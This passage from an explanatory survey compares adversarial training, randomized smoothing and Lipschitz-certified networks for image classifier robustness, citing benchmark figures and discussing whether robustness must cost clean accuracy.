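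Published test results for the same network sometimes differ. Bunzel lists MeanSparse at 75.28% robust accuracy for ℓ∞, but Croce and colleagues' RobustBench table gives 73.10%. Croce and colleagues invite stronger evaluations from outside researchers, which may explain the lower figure.

Even so, adversarial training is the better choice for a user who doesn't need a proof. It has higher clean accuracy than smoothing and needs only one run of the model per prediction. However, Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a typical adversarial training step takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

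The choice between the two certified approaches is less clear. The denoised vision transformer certifies 65.5% of images at radius 0.5, so it certifies at least that many at 0.42. That is about ten points more than the larger LipNeXt certifies at 0.42, with similar clean accuracy. At radius 0.14, they may perform similarly. LipNeXt certifies 81.7%, and the vision transformer's figure must be between 79.3% and 91.2%. LipNeXt needs only a single run, which is a strong reason to prefer it at small radii.

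On ImageNet, smoothing reaches higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt. A LipNeXt network with two billion parameters has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, while Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network had 57% and 37% in 2019. At radius 0.14, the best LipNeXt figure is 41.2%, while *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports 56.1% for ordinary smoothing. The smoothing results may come from smaller samples of test images, but that would not explain gaps this wide.

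Noise-based certificates for today's large models still appear to be experimental, though researchers have tested them on vision transformers and on models that answer questions about images. Smoothing has an advantage here over methods that rely on a Lipschitz bound, because attention, the central operation in transformers, has no such bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by those methods at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The main obstacle for smoothing is the computation it requires. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes certificates that need some 2,000 runs per input as often too computationally demanding to deploy. Lost accuracy is another obstacle, and Bai and colleagues report that it makes many practitioners reluctant to adopt robust classifiers of any kind.

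### Must robustness cost accuracy?

If every robust classifier had to lose clean accuracy, the loss would not be a particular fault of smoothing. Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss can be unavoidable, and they constructed a classification problem to prove it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees two kinds of feature. In a version with specific numbers:

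- One strong feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d.

A single weak feature carries little information, but the average of all d weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its sign is correct with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can move the mean from ηy to −ηy, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. With d = 3,072, this change is only 0.11 per feature. It is too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that relies on that feature alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

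No classifier can have both 99% clean accuracy and high robustness here, however much training data it has. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an example with label +1 and a correct strong feature, the result looks exactly like an unaltered example with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. A classifier that gets one right must therefore get the other wrong. The strong feature is correct in 95% of examples and wrong in 5%, a ratio of 19 to 1, so a classifier that errs on 1% of clean data is right on at most 19% of attacked data.

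Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real images are not like this. They found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set was about 0.21, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a perturbation smaller than r leaves an image closer to its original than to any image of another class. A rule that copies the label of the nearest image is then both accurate and robust on those images. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods and not from the data.

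Their argument proves that such a classifier exists for a known set of images, but learning one that works on new images is much harder. Nearest-neighbour classifiers get only about 35% of CIFAR-10 test images right, according to Bai and colleagues. Distances between photographs in a dataset also don't show where one class ends and another begins. A human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that some images lie within 0.031 of a picture that people would label differently. That limits robust accuracy at this attack size to around 90%, but a classifier could still label every clean image correctly.

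Current networks are well below that limit. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of generated data and fitted formulas to the results. From these formulas, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about the level they estimated for people. Their best network reached 73.7%. Reaching human level with present methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards. These results support Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues' view that much of the shortfall comes from the methods, but training larger networks alone is unlikely to remove it.

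The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training varies with the task. Bunzel compared robust networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss on CIFAR-10 was 3.5 points for ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 and 7.6 for ℓ∞ attacks of 0.031. On CIFAR-100 it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when he counted only exact matches in design. The best ℓ2 network in the table has higher clean accuracy than the undefended network (95.5% against 94.8%), but it is also larger and trained on generated images, both of which would probably help an undefended network too. None of the 186 robust networks in Bunzel's survey matched the best undefended accuracy on its dataset, which for CIFAR-10 was 99.5%.
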